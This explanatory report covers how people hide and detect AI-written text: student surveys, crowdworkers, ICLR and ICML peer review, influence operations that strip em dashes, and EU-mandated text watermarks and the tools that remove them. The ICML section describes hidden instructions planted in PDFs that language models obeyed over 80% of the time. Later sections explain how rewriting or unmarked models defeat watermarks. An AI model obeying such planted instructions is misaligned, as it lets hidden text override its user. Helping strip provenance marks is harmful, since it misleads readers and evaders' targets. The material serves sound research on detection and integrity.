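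KQED, a public broadcaster in California, points out that the students may have under-reported their own use, overestimated their peers', or both. Overestimating is easy because a classmate who talks about ChatGPT is more noticeable than one who never opens it. But students also hide their use from one another, which would make the peer figure too low. The gap is therefore good evidence that self-reports are unreliable, but poor evidence of how many students use AI. Kale thinks the main cause is shame, since students don't want their peers to think they are dishonest or can't do the work.

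Better survey methods may not solve the problem. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on respondents who give socially acceptable answers, warns that techniques meant to encourage honesty can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, host Hal Weitzman suggests that employees, unlike students, might exaggerate their AI use because most employers now want them to use it. Imas agrees that the context matters and says that asking about AI use in two ways can reveal bias in the answers. An employee could easily exaggerate AI use to a manager and hide it from a client.

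Hiding AI use at work seems to be common. In a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees said they hid their AI use and presented AI-generated work as their own. That figure probably includes people who broke a company rule as well as people who sent a chatbot's email under their own name, which many employers would not mind.

### Paid online studies

Researchers pay people small sums online to answer surveys, label data and summarise texts. The researchers usually need human answers, but the participants are anonymous, work alone and earn more per hour if they finish quickly.

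In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was only a few dozen people, and a chatbot saves a lot of effort on a long summary written for low pay.

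In a follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers who received no instructions about AI used it. Asking workers not to use it, and adding obstacles such as disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. A request can therefore reduce AI use without a detector or a penalty, perhaps because some workers had not realised that the researchers minded. However, summaries from workers who were asked not to use AI contained fewer of the essential keywords.

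Such obstacles are probably less effective now. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent filling in surveys passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the questions researchers insert to catch careless or automated respondents.

Some researchers look for traces that pasting leaves in an answer. Buschmann (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, registered an experiment in which about 450 people write an ending to a short story. One group is allowed to use AI, one is not, and one receives no instruction. Afterwards, everyone says whether they used AI. Software then flags answers by the kind of quotation marks they contain, because text from chatbot websites may use different characters from typed text.

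Comparing those flags with people's own reports could show how many deny using AI, but only if the flags are accurate. The method flags answers whose quotation marks are all straight. Many ordinary keyboards produce straight marks in a web form, so it could flag people who typed every word. It also can't flag answers without quotation marks. Random assignment helps with the false flags. If answers people typed themselves trigger the flag equally often in all three groups, a higher rate among people who were allowed to use AI would still reflect real use.

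### AI-written reviews at ICLR

Machine-learning conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers unpaid, often several within a few weeks. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI had assisted with at least 15.8% of the reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The AI-assisted reviews often recommended higher scores than human-written ones. For ICLR 2026, Pangram estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews. Its detector flagged none of the untouched human reviews in Saha and colleagues' tests, so few of these flags are likely to be wrong, but the 21% would leave out most AI-written reviews that someone had disguised.

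The two figures come from different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth from 2024 to 2026. They also don't show how many reviewers broke a rule, because ICLR allowed reviewers and authors to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

ICLR responded by using detectors only to choose which papers and reviews its senior reviewers should examine. Because detectors can be wrong, it promised to act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Authors who used AI extensively without disclosing it could have their papers rejected, and reviewers who posted very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected too.

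This approach protects honest people from a detector's mistakes, but it mainly punishes carelessness. A reviewer who had a chatbot write the whole review, checked the facts and told nobody would probably go unpunished. The approach may be acceptable for protecting authors from bad reviews, but it can't enforce a disclosure rule.

### The hidden phrases at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a way to enforce a ban on language models in peer review without judging reviewers' writing style. Reviewers for its 2026 meeting worked under one of two policies. Policy A forbade any use of language models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Policy A applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was acceptable. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, a violation could lead to the rejection of the reviewer's own papers.

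Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers adapted Rao and colleagues' method. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each submitted paper. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a review under Policy A contained both phrases, a person checked it in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

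The chance of picking any given pair is less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use both phrases by accident. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged any review. ICML received roughly 80,000 reviews. If all of them were human-written, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 800, which is about as many as the hidden phrases caught in total.

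| Result at ICML 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews flagged under Policy A | 795, about 1% of all reviews |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Reviewers who lost at least one paper of their own | 398 |
| Papers rejected | 497, about 2% of submissions |
| Reviewers removed altogether | 51 |

ICML could impose this penalty because it requires each submission to nominate a qualified reviewer and can reject the submission if that reviewer breaks the rules. The other 108 reviewers were not serving on behalf of a current submission, so ICML only deleted their reviews or removed them as reviewers. Many of the rejected papers must have had co-authors who broke no rules.

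The 1% figure understates how common violations were, partly because it is a share of all reviews, including those written under Policy B, which allowed some AI use. The method also detects only reviewers who gave the PDF to a chatbot and kept most of the chatbot's wording. In experiments before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If the rate during reviewing was 80%, reviewers used a chatbot this way for about 990 reviews, and the method missed nearly 200 of them because the model ignored the instruction. The method would not detect a reviewer who wrote a review and then asked a chatbot to polish it, which Policy A also forbade.

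### Whether the trap would work twice

The hidden phrases were public knowledge for almost the entire review period, yet 506 ICML reviewers were still caught. Plain copying has also persisted among students, but the ICML reviewers were machine learning researchers, who understand language models better than most people, and they were risking their own papers.

A second attempt would probably catch fewer people. The organisers say the trap isn't difficult to get round, and hundreds of rejections have made it better known. People who no longer fall for it may have stopped using AI, or may just be using it more carefully.

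The trap could also fail without any change in reviewers' behaviour. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and documents to hijack AI assistants, so AI companies train their models to ignore such instructions. A model that resists these attacks better will also be less likely to insert ICML's phrases. Better models may therefore weaken the trap, just as they probably helped make "delve" rare again.

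Besides counting reviews that contain the planted phrases, ICML could use writing style to estimate the share of all Policy A reviews written by AI, without accusing any individual. If the count fell next year but the estimated share did not, the trap would have become less effective without reducing AI use.

Teachers can set the same trap by hiding an instruction in an assignment. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes a system for this and assumes that students copy the question into a chatbot unaltered. The paper doesn't treat a missing phrase as proof that a student worked alone. A blind student's screen reader may read the hidden instruction aloud, and the student might then follow it as part of the assignment.

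### Scammers and propagandists who remove signs of AI

Criminals and propagandists also read about the signs of AI writing. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a scam network, probably based in Cambodia, that asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes or appears to have removed them before publication. OpenAI concluded that the scammers knew people were discussing em dashes online as a sign of AI.

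OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two influence operations that removed or avoided em dashes in AI-generated text. One promoted the cause of an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. At least one of its published articles was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but without the em dashes. The other, probably run from Russia, planted articles in African news outlets. Its operator asked for text without em dashes and in the style of a human journalist. One article on a Ghanaian website was garbled because somebody had deleted the dashes without repairing the sentences.

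Not every operator removed the em dashes from AI-written text. OpenAI named a probable Chinese operation "Nine—emdash Line" partly because its social media posts still contained them. The name also refers to the nine-dash line, which China draws on maps to claim most of the South China Sea.

Other operators were more worried about revealing their nationality. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They were promoting a supposed research institute in Israel. Its website, which they had not written with ChatGPT, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call the coalition the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours.

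### How the companies found them

Removing an em dash from an article may fool readers, but OpenAI noticed the change by comparing the published article with ChatGPT's original text. For these accounts, the company had the kind of archive that Krishna and colleagues proposed for teachers in 2023. Investigators could search for the generated text online, match it to posts and pages, and see who ran them.

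Users also revealed a lot through their behaviour. The operators in the Israeli institute case wrote prompts in Russian and used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese while posing online as Americans. They also had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which discussed how to avoid detection by social media platforms. In a romance scam run from Cambodia, one user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

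Other companies supplied part of the evidence. Information from Meta led OpenAI to the operation in Africa, and Meta banned its Facebook pages. In a separate case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly used to send fraudulent messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including influence operations, scams and fraud, and says the company shared what it learned with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

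OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour because a single request, such as to translate a message, change some code or design a website, often doesn't show whether the user is committing fraud. An earlier OpenAI report, from June 2025, describes fraudulent applicants for remote jobs who used ChatGPT to complete application tasks. An employer who saw only the finished application would have seen the kind of work that many honest applicants also produce with AI.

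An AI-text detector would often have been the wrong tool anyway. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked on the Israeli institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere, so ordinary text matching would have exposed them. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a fake research centre. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Even a perfect detector would have classified much of the centre's published material as human-written, because it seems to have been original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

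AI use can also leave no text to examine. In a 2025 case, Anthropic found an influence business that used Claude to decide when its fake social media accounts should comment, like or share.

Editors could learn more by checking the author than by running an AI detector. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under seven invented names and used ChatGPT to revise the English. A detector's result would have meant little, because many honest writers also have AI polish their English. In the African case, the author supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library. His byline appeared on 53 articles, and each editor could have made the same search in a few minutes.

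The companies report only on the operators they caught, so their reports can't show what share of propagandists disguise AI text or how many succeed. Outsiders can't inspect the account records, and OpenAI often describes an operation's origin as only likely.

A larger gap comes from models that the companies don't run. One banned ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, had used ChatGPT to edit reports about a campaign with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The campaign ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers. ChatGPT had refused to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the reports suggested that the group went ahead without it. OpenAI learned of this only through those reports.

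### Stakes, effort and evidence

The settings differ less in how easy it is to disguise text than in who else has evidence.

| Setting | Likely cost of exposure | Usual effort to hide AI use | Who may hold evidence besides the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| University coursework | Failed assignment, sometimes expulsion | From none to hours of editing | The student, through drafts and typing records |
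| Freelance and office work | Lost trust or clients | Saying nothing | The employer, if it supplies the AI tool |
| Paid online studies | Lost payment | Little or none | The survey platform, through pasting and typing |
| Reviewing for ICML 2026 | Rejection of one's own papers | None, among those caught | The organisers, who chose the hidden phrases |
| Influence operations | Banned accounts and public exposure | Removing dashes, hiding location and nationality | AI companies and social media platforms |

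Higher stakes don't reliably make people more careful. Some ICML reviewers risked months of research to save a few hours, while some students who had not cheated spent hours lowering a detector score. One reason may be that students at universities with published AI limits expect a check on every thesis, while reviewers have seldom heard of anyone being caught. The comparison is rough because ICML's method could catch only reviewers who had not hidden their AI use.

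Evidence from outside the text, such as account activity, is hard to remove by rewriting. But the account activity that exposes propagandists would rarely help a teacher. A propagandist uses ChatGPT for weeks, writes to it in one language while posing as a speaker of another, and publishes the results where investigators can find them. A student who asks for 1,000 words on the causes of the First World War looks like millions of other users, many of whom have legitimate reasons to ask, and hands the essay in privately. An AI company could match the request to the essay only if a university gave it the essay to search for.

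## Watermarks required by law and the first attempts to remove them, 2026

OpenAI could match a propagandist's article to an account because it still had the original text. A watermark gives people without such records some evidence, though weaker, because the pattern stays in the words wherever a user pastes them. On 2 August 2026 European law began requiring AI companies to mark their systems' output, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use watermarks for text. Within days of Anthropic announcing its watermark, developers were offering software that they said would remove it.

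### How a key marks a text

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". A language model might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and few readers would care which. Normally the model uses a random number to choose. With a watermark, it uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can recompute them and check whether the text matches them more often than it would by chance.

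In the simplest scheme, the green-list method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, the key and the preceding word determine which words the model slightly favours. To check a text, software counts its favoured words. Suppose the text has T words, G of them favoured, and the favoured set is a share γ of the vocabulary. Somebody writing without the key will use about γT favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count is above that expectation:

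z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1−γ))

In a 200-word passage with γ = 0.5, a human writer would use about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the passage contains 140, z is 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7. Such a high count would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million passages.

If a user rewrites the second half without knowing the key, the untouched 100 words still contain about 70 favoured words and the new 100 contain about 50. The total of 120 gives a z-score of 2.8, which would occur by chance roughly three times in 1,000. A university that accepted this score as proof would wrongly flag nearly 30 of 10,000 honest passages.

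Watermarks in longer texts are much easier to detect after rewriting. A marked text of 2,000 words has about 1,400 favoured words, and about 1,200 after someone rewrites half of it. The standard deviation for a text of this length is 22.4, so z is still about 8.9, higher than for the short passage before any editing. To get below 2.33, the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, the user would have to replace about 87% of the long text but only 59% of the short one.

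These figures assume that the user rewrites one continuous stretch. Scattered changes weaken the watermark more, because replacing a word also changes the context for the choices after it. Google's SynthID-Text and OpenAI's textGrain both use the four preceding tokens as context, according to Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* A detector can therefore check a token only if that token and the four before it survive. If a quarter of the tokens change at random, the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. This helps explain the result in Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

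A watermark with a shorter context would survive editing better, but it would cause more false positives. Common word pairs such as "of the" appear in everybody's writing, and if a key favours many of them, the detector will flag many human texts.

### How SynthID-Text differs

The green-list method makes some words more likely, which measurably raises the text's perplexity. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, can avoid this rise. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification* that SynthID-Text draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities and runs a tournament between them. The key and the preceding words determine a number for each candidate, and the candidate with the higher number advances.

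A single round with two candidates shows why the watermark leaves each word's overall probability unchanged. If the model gives "grey" a probability of 90% and "overcast" 10%, both candidates will be "grey" in 81% of draws, both will be "overcast" in 1%, and they will differ in the remaining 18%. When they differ, the key determines the winner. Over many different sentences, each word wins about half of those contests, so "grey" appears 81% + 9% = 90% of the time, the same as without a watermark. A detector with the key recomputes the numbers for the words in the text and averages them. The average is higher in watermarked text because the winning words had higher numbers.

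The example also shows why the watermark is weak where one word is much more likely than the others. The key determined only 18% of the draws. It would determine half of them if the two words were equally likely, and none after "2 + 2 =".

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. At a false positive rate of 1%, their detector caught 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On computer code, its AUROC was 0.55 and 0.57 for the two models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They used the simplest detector available, so a company's own detector may do better.

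OpenAI reports higher rates for textGrain. Its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, but did substantially worse on mathematics, according to Rijo. The two sets of results come from different models, subjects and detectors, so they don't show which watermark is stronger. OpenAI said textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures.

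textGrain also leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that it has an explicit "entropy budget", which limits how much of the model's natural variety the watermark may use up. A larger budget would make the mark easier to find but the chatbot's answers more repetitive.

### False positives from a single key

Unlike with AI detectors, the average false positive rate of a watermark check can be calculated in advance. Dao and colleagues found that this rate may not apply to a particular company, because it is an average over all possible keys, and a company generally picks one key and uses it on everything. If 90% of keys never flag a human text and the other 10% flag one in ten, the average is 1%, but a company that drew a bad key would have a rate of 10%.

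Researchers tested 1,000 keys for each of several schemes on collections of up to 10,000 unwatermarked texts. Most textGrain keys stayed close to the advertised false positive rate of 1%, but on the worst collection 4.5% of them flagged more than 1.5% of the texts.

SynthID-Text did much worse with the trained detector that its developers emphasise. No formula gives this detector's threshold, so the operator has to set it using a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues set it on ordinary web pages, it worked well on other web pages from the same collection. But on Python code, it wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of files with every key, and over a third on average. On each of their 12 text collections, the detector tended to work for nearly every key or fail for every key.

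The companies keep their settings secret, so these tests used reconstructions, and Google or Anthropic may calibrate on more varied text. But no sample can include every kind of writing that a university receives. Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold, 0.0025% instead of 1%, for schemes that have a formula. This eliminated the bad keys in their tests, and textGrain still caught 99.9% of marked passages of 1,000 tokens. Detection fell more for short passages. The correction doesn't work for SynthID-Text's trained detector.

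Watermarks should be fairer than AI detectors to second-language writers who use no AI, because the check relies on a key rather than on style. But when people write in their own language and have Claude translate, Anthropic says the translation carries the full watermark, since Claude chooses every word.

### The watermark OpenAI did not release

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed the approach behind SynthID-Text in 2022. OpenAI built a text watermark but did not release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that this was partly because of a survey on whether users would leave.

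Nemecek and colleagues summarise other reasons OpenAI gave that year. Users could remove the mark easily, and even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags at ChatGPT's scale. Watermarking would also burden non-native speakers more, because they rely more on AI for writing help. These are real problems with any company's watermark. But the risk of losing users is greatest for a company that marks its text while its rivals don't, so a law that binds all of them should reduce that risk.

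### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI to make its output recognisable by software. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In a study the European Commission published in May 2026, robustness includes resilience to editing, and reliability includes how hard the mark is to forge.

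The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* describes the article's other provisions. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law requires AI-generated text to be marked, but it doesn't require students to declare anything, and it leaves universities to decide what the mark means.

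The Commission published its Code of Practice on 31 July, two days before the rules took effect. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the code can presume that it complies with the law. About 190 organisations have signed, including 82 that signed the part on marking.

A company doesn't necessarily break the law if users can remove its watermark. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards (2026) points to the words "technically feasible" and to the code's section on robustness, which asks companies to prepare for plausible attacks and keep reviewing them. She expects a company that does so to be safe even if some people strip its marks.

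Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and text generated before 2 August needs no mark, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* (2026). A teacher who finds no mark in an essay from the autumn therefore can't rule out that an older model wrote it.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the European rules. Its marking requirements cover images, video and audio, so the law matters much less for essays. Edwards reports that it will also require large platforms to avoid stripping marks from the content they host, as far as technically feasible.

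### Who marks text, and who can check it

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a watermark that users cannot turn off. OpenAI announced a narrower plan on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

| Company | Text that carries a mark | Who can check for it |
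|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products | No public tool, as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, and businesses checking their own output |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex output for eligible users in the EU, plus products whose developers opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations among those that may apply for access, so a university can apply but a student who wants to contest a result apparently can't. The company lists three kinds of mark, for text from its own products, text from cloud partners, and files. In early November, four older Claude models still had only one of them. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark, and doesn't reveal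 the user or the conversation.

Most people therefore still can't test a text for Claude's mark, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic plans to give more people access, and the blogger Goedecke thinks the European rules will eventually require AI companies to offer free checks to every EU citizen.

Even with wider access, teachers would have to check several detectors, because each company uses its own key and there is no shared service. Each additional detector would increase the chance of a false flag, as would searching another company's stored output.

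### Complaints and cancellations

Google had marked Gemini's text for two years without much protest, but Anthropic's announcement set off a reaction within days. In the United States, Google searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week, and some subscribers cancelled, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*. No figures on cancellations seem to be public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's earlier worry about losing users was justified.

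One complaint was about quality. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) called it "unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice an iota of clarity" to embed hidden clues. Nemecek and colleagues tested how much the method affects output. Across 500 prompts, watermarked prose differed from unmarked prose no more than two unmarked answers generated with different random numbers differed from each other. On 364 programming problems, one model did as well with the watermark as without it, while the other's success rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. These were small open models running the public version of the method, so the results support but do not confirm Anthropic's assurance about Claude. Only Anthropic could release matching Claude answers with and without the watermark.

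Other users feared that the watermark would identify them. Anthropic says it carries no information about a person, organisation or chat. The published method stores no such information, but a company could still trace a text to a customer by giving each one a separate key and checking which key matched. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether a company does this, so neither Anthropic nor its critics can settle the question without an independent audit.

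A third complaint came from people who use Claude as an editor. Edwards reports that small businesses and fiction writers feared a mark would make their work look wholly machine-written and damage their reputations. The Paris entrepreneur behind the most popular removal tool told Business Insider that he supports attribution but objects to a method that "treats authorship as a binary thing". Like the honest students who run their own essays through humanizers, some people who want to remove a mark only want to hide help that their readers might misjudge.

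### Removal tools that nobody can test

That entrepreneur's first version took about five hours to build and soon had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub. Another developer claimed 8,500 users in a day, but Business Insider could not verify this. Stars are bookmarks, many of them from curious programmers, so they are weak evidence of how many texts people have cleaned.

Many of the early tools mainly deleted hidden characters or file metadata, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026). This does not remove Anthropic's text watermark, which is a pattern in the choice of words. Removing it means changing many of the words, and some developers admitted that this part of their software did not work yet.

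Even if a tool rewrites the text, its seller can't prove that the watermark is gone without running the text through Anthropic's detector before and after. Testing on the public version of SynthID-Text with a made-up key would show how the method responds to rewriting, but not how strongly Anthropic applies the mark, where its detector's threshold lies, or whether the system stops marking when word choice is narrow. An ordinary AI detector can't confirm removal either, because it looks for a chatbot's style and doesn't check for the watermark. Buyers of watermark removers therefore have to rely on the seller's claims, whereas buyers of humanizers can at least compare detector scores.

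Keeping the detector private makes evasion less certain, but it also keeps watermark evidence from most teachers. Konrad Kollnig, a law professor at Maastricht University, told Business Insider that once a detector is public, anyone can use it to build removal tools. Sadasivan and colleagues' 2023 experiments with repeated checks support him. Restricting access to universities may not be enough, because someone could resell watermark checks, as sellers already do with AI-detector reports. Companies can limit how many checks each user makes, as the code suggests, and can return only a yes or no, which gives evaders less guidance than a score.

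Making or sharing a remover is probably legal in the EU, because the AI Act puts duties on AI companies and does not expressly forbid others from removing marks. If the tool rewrites the text with AI, though, the tool's provider may have to mark the new version, as Dmitri Roussinov of the University of Strathclyde pointed out. Lawyers disagree about Anthropic's terms. Kollnig sees nothing in them against making or sharing such tools, but Edwards thinks a ban on bypassing "protective measures" could cover it. Anthropic's usage policy does prohibit users from removing the mark and presenting the text as human-made.

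### What survives rewriting

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that replacing every word will. Nemecek and colleagues report that independent studies of similar watermarks had similar results. Marks survive small edits and mixing with human text if enough marked words remain. Paraphrasing with another model greatly weakens them, and translation removes them. In Krishna and colleagues' 2023 experiment, heavy automatic rewriting cut a watermark check's detection rate by almost half.

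The obvious deterrent to removing a watermark by rewriting is that the text could get worse. Raschka, who writes about language models, points out that someone without the key doesn't know which words carry the mark and has to change many of them. Some commercial humanizers have damaged text by altering names, numbers and quotations, although nobody outside the companies can yet say which of those tools removes Claude's mark.

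*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the person removing the mark can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer as the original. The second is that they have a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, repeated many times, can lead from one good answer to a wide range of others.

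The proof relies on the fact that a question such as "Discuss the causes of the First World War" has an enormous number of equally good answers. A watermark with a low false positive rate can cover only a small share of them, because otherwise it would flag human answers too. Someone who keeps making small changes, and rejects any that lower the quality, moves from one good answer to another and eventually reaches one that is practically random, which almost certainly has no mark. They don't need the key or to know which watermark the company uses.

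Zhang and colleagues also tried this on watermarked news text from a small open model, using three published watermarks. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list method, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. All three averages ended below 1.645, the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. For the texts whose watermark had been removed, GPT-4 only slightly preferred the watermarked originals, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

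The theorem guarantees a text of equal quality, but that text may say something different. A student who needs an essay worth the same mark can still use it. It is much less useful to a scientist whose abstract has to report particular results, since most abstracts of equal quality would describe experiments the scientist never ran. The second assumption also fails when few good answers exist, but a watermark is hard to embed in those cases anyway.

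The assumption about judging quality gets easier to meet as models improve, because a model that can write a good essay can usually recognise one. Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks remain useful. A watermark that survives only copying can make cheating less convenient and help developers keep AI text out of their training data, but it won't stop a determined person.

### Content credentials that disappear by accident

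The signed metadata attached to files is much easier to check than a text watermark, but also easier to lose. Anthropic offers a free public tool that looks for its content credentials, and OpenAI has public tools for its images and audio. According to Anthropic, taking a screenshot, converting the file to another format or saving it again can remove the metadata. OpenAI says uploading, downloading and sharing can too. Someone who posts an AI-generated picture on a site that discards metadata can remove the credential without knowing it existed.

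Many honest people lose credentials because their software removes them, so a missing credential is not a sign of concealment. Someone who does want to hide an image's origin can remove the credentials deliberately. Since May 2026, OpenAI has therefore combined credentials with a SynthID watermark in the image itself. Google designed the watermark to withstand screenshots, resizing and compression, so it can still reveal the image's origin after the metadata is gone. A credential that is present can also mislead. Edwards mentions a case in which attackers had broken the C2PA system in high-end phones.

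### Switching to unmarked models

People can avoid a watermark by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. SynthID-Text and textGrain add the watermark while the model chooses words, and they are part of the software that runs the model. Someone who runs their own copy controls that software and can leave the watermark out.

Developers could respond by building the mark into the model itself. In GaussMark, one of the schemes Dao and colleagues tested, the developer adds a secret pattern of small random changes to the model's internal numbers, so every copy produces marked text. Dao and colleagues say users can't easily disable such marks. But checking for the mark is more demanding, because it requires the model as well as the key. At the stricter threshold Dao and colleagues recommend, the check caught 89.4% of marked passages, compared with 99.4% at the usual one.

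Many users can avoid a watermark without technical skill by switching to another chatbot. A student in Chicago who dislikes Claude's mark can use ChatGPT, which doesn't mark its text there by default. Outside the EU, a company that marks its text therefore still competes with others that don't, as OpenAI would have in 2024. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the mark by region, which suggests that it might later stop marking text in some regions.

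A watermark check can find only text from tools that add watermarks. If half of the 150 AI-written essays in the earlier example of 1,000 came from unmarked tools, even a perfect check would find at most 75. Nobody has measured the actual share from unmarked tools, or how many people have switched chatbots because of a watermark.

### Ordinary users and determined ones

Edwards predicts that unscrupulous people will evade automatic marks and people who object on principle will find services without them. She thinks most people who are neither criminals nor technical enthusiasts will accept the marks rather than bother with "dodgy off-site apps", so the watermark will probably remain effective in everyday use. Sabrina Ramonov, an AI educator who built one of the removal tools, expects the same behavior but sees it as a reason to object to watermarks. She wrote on X that they "punish normal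 users, not bad actors".

How much this matters depends on who the checker is trying to catch. Propagandists and scammers already remove em dashes and hide their locations, so they would probably rewrite their text or switch tools if a watermark could expose them. For them, Ramonov is probably right. Most students who paste in a chatbot's essay are ordinary users in Edwards's sense. Many would do nothing about a watermark, as 506 ICML reviewers did nothing about hidden phrases that had been public for weeks. But students facing a check on every thesis, as in parts of China, have spent hours and money on lowering their scores. If universities routinely checked for watermarks, many more people would probably try to remove them than in August 2026, when almost nobody could run a check.

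Edwards expects that evidence that someone used a removal tool will be damaging in a consumer or copyright case, and that the other side's lawyers will cite the same tools to argue that a missing watermark proves nothing.

Universities with access to Anthropic's detector could test her prediction by having Anthropic check each term's essays for the mark and running the same essays through a good AI detector, without accusing anyone. If the share with a mark fell while the share that looked AI-written stayed the same, students would be removing marks or moving to unmarked tools. The comparison would have to account for older models gaining marks during the first year, and it would miss students who evaded both checks.

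## Whether enforcement reduces AI use or only visible AI use

After a university starts checking essays for AI, its detector may flag fewer of them because some students have stopped using AI or because others have learned to hide it. The number of flagged essays alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

### One fall in flags, two possible causes

In the earlier example, 150 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and the detector catches 90% of them. Suppose the university announces that it will punish AI use, and 90 of the 150 AI users respond by rewriting their essays, by hand or with a humanizer. If the detector catches only 20% of rewritten essays, it finds 18 of those 90 and 54 of the other 60.

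Now suppose that 70 of the 150 give up AI and write their own essays, and the other 80 don't rewrite their AI text. The detector finds 72 of those 80.

| | Before the announcement | 90 students rewrite | 70 students stop using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 150 | 150 | 80 |
| AI-written essays caught | 135 | 72 | 72 |
| Honest essays flagged | 8.5 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Share of all essays flagged | about 14% | about 8% | about 8% |

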